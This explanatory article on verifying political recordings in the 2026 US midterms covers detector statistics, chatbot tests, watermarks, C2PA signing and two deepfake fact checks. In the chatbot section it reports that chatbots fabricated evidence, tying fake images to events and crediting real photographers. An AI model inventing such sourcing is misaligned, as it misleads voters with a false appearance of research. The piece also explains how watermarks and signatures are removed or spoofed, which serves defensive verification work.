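Detectors help least when someone wants to prove a recording genuine. Suppose a reporter thinks a leaked clip has a 60% chance of being genuine, and a detector that is right about 90% of both genuine and fake clips rates it genuine. The reporter should then be 93% sure it is genuine (0.54 ÷ 0.58). If the detector catches only half the fakes from the newest generators, the same result should make her only 73% sure (0.54 ÷ 0.74). She usually can't know which figure applies, because she doesn't know which generator a forger would have used.

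Six detectors correctly rated the Mel Gibson video real. But running more detectors helps less than it seems to, because tools trained on similar clips tend to miss the same fakes.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people check a suspicious picture by asking a chatbot. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested how well this works between February and August 2026. Its researchers used AI tools to make fake evidence of election fraud, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

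Some of the wrong answers included invented evidence. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that chatbots had tied AI images to particular events and credited them to real photographers. A voter would find such an answer more convincing than a bare "yes" because it looks researched.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar failure when it tested chatbots on videos from OpenAI's Sora with the visible watermark removed. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78% (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). Gemini, the best of the three, identified 22% of them, far below the 62% that Xue's participants managed on different clips.

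Chatbots fail at this partly because they don't keep a searchable list of every picture they have made. Unless a chatbot runs a separate check for hidden marks, it judges a picture by its visible content, and a good fake looks like a picture of a real event. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that a chatbot in the Philippines failed to recognise a fabricated photograph of a lawmaker that it had generated. The man who made the picture told AFP that he did it "for fun" with Google's image generator, and the picture drew more than a million views, according to NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI*.

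Chatbots have also struggled with genuine pictures, which matters more when a politician is lying about one. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked seven models to confirm that ten news photographs by professional photojournalists were real and to identify where and when each was taken, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. All seven failed to identify the photographs' origins correctly, NDTV reported.

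AI companies object to some of these tests. After the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported chatbot errors, Google replied that the researchers had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The objection is reasonable, since the models the Tow Center tested are also out of date. But the Brennan Center repeated its test after 2 August 2026, when a California law began requiring AI companies to put hidden marks in their images, and most chatbots still did badly. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that these chatbots weren't looking for the marks.

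Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot in the later test that read the hidden data, and that its performance improved. When Gemini found none, it gave no definite answer and advised the user to look for other sources. That is less satisfying than a verdict but much safer, because material without hidden data could be either genuine or fake.

The Brennan Center also repeated its attempts to make fakes in October, using six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests for fake evidence of election fraud with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, so voters had to know to check for the hidden one.

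Chatbots did better with written claims. All six in the Brennan Center's study rejected false stories about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, even when the researchers pressed them. About a third of the answers still contained a factual error. A voter may learn more by asking a chatbot whether an event happened than by asking whether a picture of it is real, at least for familiar rumours. The chatbot will have less to draw on if the recording has just appeared and nobody has reported on it.

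### Watermarks and company detectors

An AI company can recognize its own output more reliably than an outsider can, because it can hide a mark in everything it generates. Google's SynthID, for example, makes slight changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026 and released a checking tool. The tool handles still images and audio but not video, according to EBU Spotlight, a verification site run by the European Broadcasting Union. It would be little use for checking a typical campaign ad. Google's Gemini can check images and video for SynthID.

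California's law requires large AI companies to provide a free public detector. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, examined 13 companies together with WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator's report, found that seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images made with the company's own generator.

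A company's detector can show only whether that company's watermark is present, just as ElevenLabs could rule out only its own tool in the Jeremy Moss case. Open-source generators are a particular problem, since users can often turn off the watermark or remove the code that adds it.

Even a detected AI watermark can mislead. If someone uses AI to brighten a genuine photograph of a senator accepting cash, the new copy may carry a watermark, which the senator could cite as proof that the scene is fake. An ally could even edit the photograph with AI for that purpose and circulate the marked copy. To rebut the claim, a reporter would need the original photograph.

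### Signing a recording at the source

Provenance data can give a reporter evidence that a recording is genuine. The main standard for this data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The data works like a seal that anyone can check.

A camera that supports the standard calculates a hash of each recording, which is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, even one pixel. The camera puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the signature. They can also recalculate the file's hash, and if it matches the signed one, the contents haven't changed.

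Each later edit made with software that supports C2PA adds to the record. If a television producer trims the video, the software creates a new hash, notes the cut and signs a new record that refers to the camera's. A viewer can then trace the file from camera to broadcast and see that someone shortened it. This would help expose misleading edits like the ads that cut Talarico off before "and a lock on the door", though the viewer would still need the longer recording to learn what was missing.

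A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, and the resulting footage would carry a valid signature. Someone who stole a camera's secret key could sign anything. Viewers must also trust the companies that issue the keys.

The data often disappears before voters see the recording. Many platforms make a new, smaller copy of each upload, which may not include the data. A screenshot or screen recording loses it too. Platforms can read the data first and add a visible label, but they do this unevenly. In a March 2026 audit by Indicator, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

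Those results are about labels on AI content, so they don't show how often a genuine recording keeps its signature. A platform may also display a label but remove the data, leaving nothing to check in a downloaded copy.

A California Assembly analysis describes a state plan to label all AI output as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels online. The part covering AI companies took effect in August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes a separate law that creates duties for large platforms and for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

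Until most devices sign their recordings and most platforms keep the signatures, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a recording is fake. Suppose 3% of genuine clips and 1% of fakes reach voters with a camera's signature. Someone who gave a clip a 60% chance of being genuine before learning that it was unsigned should lower that only to 59.5% (0.582 ÷ 0.978). Secret recordings are especially likely to lack a signature. A staff member who records a senator discussing a bribe, for example, may remove the signature data because details of the device could identify her.

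### Two fact checks from autumn 2026

Investigators look for evidence outside the clip. Other footage can confirm that an event happened, as it did for the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally near Detroit. Witnesses can describe what a camera missed. The original file may be longer and clearer than the copy online, and examiners can compare it with the phone or camera that made it. The person shown may be able to prove they were somewhere else, though a politician who did what the clip shows has a reason to lie about where they were.

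On 20 September an X user posted a video of someone who looked and sounded like Vice President JD Vance. The speaker said "things are bad", complained about gas prices and a "stupid war in Iran", and asked viewers for a second chance in the midterms. The next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the video was AI-generated.

The fact-checkers found that Vance had recently said something similar. In an interview published on 15 September, the hosts of the *All-In* podcast asked for his message to voters, and he said, "Give us another chance". But he was praising the administration's record on taxes and immigration, not apologising for it. Someone who searched for the phrase could find the real interview and wrongly conclude that the video was real too.

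The fact-checkers then compared the two backgrounds. Vance sat between two flags in the interview, but in the video a picture of a couch inside a heart hung behind his head. The picture was probably a joke about a false story that his memoir described him having sex with a couch. The White House emblem on the wall in the video also had the wrong columns.

Lead Stories also ran the first 24 seconds of the video through detection tools. Only some of the results indicated AI, so a reporter who relied on a single tool could have reached the wrong answer. The best evidence came from tracing the video to a TikTok account called goodguy.ai, which had posted it with an "AI-generated" label less than five hours before it appeared on X. The caption on X mentioned only that the video had 2 million likes on TikTok.

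That label made the case unusually easy. The different background showed only that the video didn't come from the podcast, since Vance could have recorded another message elsewhere. If the creator had hidden the source and used a plain wall as the background, the fact-checkers would have had much less evidence.

In the second case, videos believed to be linked to Russia attacked two Democratic Senate candidates in late October, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Talarico in Texas. The video about Brown imitated a newscast and included a photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern of his. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up", according to 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate candidates* (2026).

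Akbik's answer is strong evidence against the video because the video's story depended on her making an allegation. The reporter didn't need to establish which parts were synthetic. Akbik might want to protect a former employer, but she was in the best position to know what she had said. Talarico's campaign also rejected the video about him, which showed a supposed former student confessing. A campaign would probably deny such a video whether or not it was true, so its denial is weaker evidence than Akbik's answer.

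Using a real person's name probably made the Brown video more believable, but it also meant reporters could call that person. If the intern had been invented, there would have been no one to deny the claims, and reporters would have had to show that Brown's office never employed her. The video's link to Russia is less certain than the fact that its claims were false, because the link was based partly on a resemblance to Russian videos from 2024.

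The Associated Press published its story a week before the election. X had removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

### Why it is harder to prove a recording genuine

One flaw can be enough to show that a clip is fake, if a genuine recording couldn't contain it. If a fake contains four such flaws and an investigator has a 50% chance of noticing each, she has a 94% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). A White House emblem with the wrong columns is good evidence, but lips slightly out of sync with the sound are not.

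Showing that a clip is genuine requires ruling out every plausible way of faking it. If a newspaper obtains a recording of a senator discussing a bribe, readers have to accept that the source made the recording, that the newspaper has the original file, that nobody altered it, that the voice is the senator's, and that the newspaper is honest about all this. A reader who is 95% sure of each point, and whose doubts are independent of one another, should be only 77% sure of all five (0.95⁵). If the reader is 80% sure of each, that falls to 33% (0.8⁵).

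The senator needs to weaken only one link. He can suggest that the source held a grudge or that the newspaper opposes his party, without explaining how anyone faked the recording. His supporters may already distrust the newspaper, in which case better forensic work won't persuade them. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check cancelled the small benefit of a false denial, but a careful fact-checker must authenticate the recording before publishing.

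A second, independent recording helps more than another test of the first. If a reader is 77% sure of each recording and the two could be fake only for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one is genuine is about 95% (1 − 0.23²). A forger would have to fake both and make them match. Public events often have several recordings, but private conversations usually have one at most.

A hidden watermark or the forger's project files could quickly expose the disputed audio of Karen Bass if it is fake. If it is genuine, the person who recorded it could make it more believable by handing over the original file or naming others who were in the room, but either step would also make it easier for Bass's office to identify that person.
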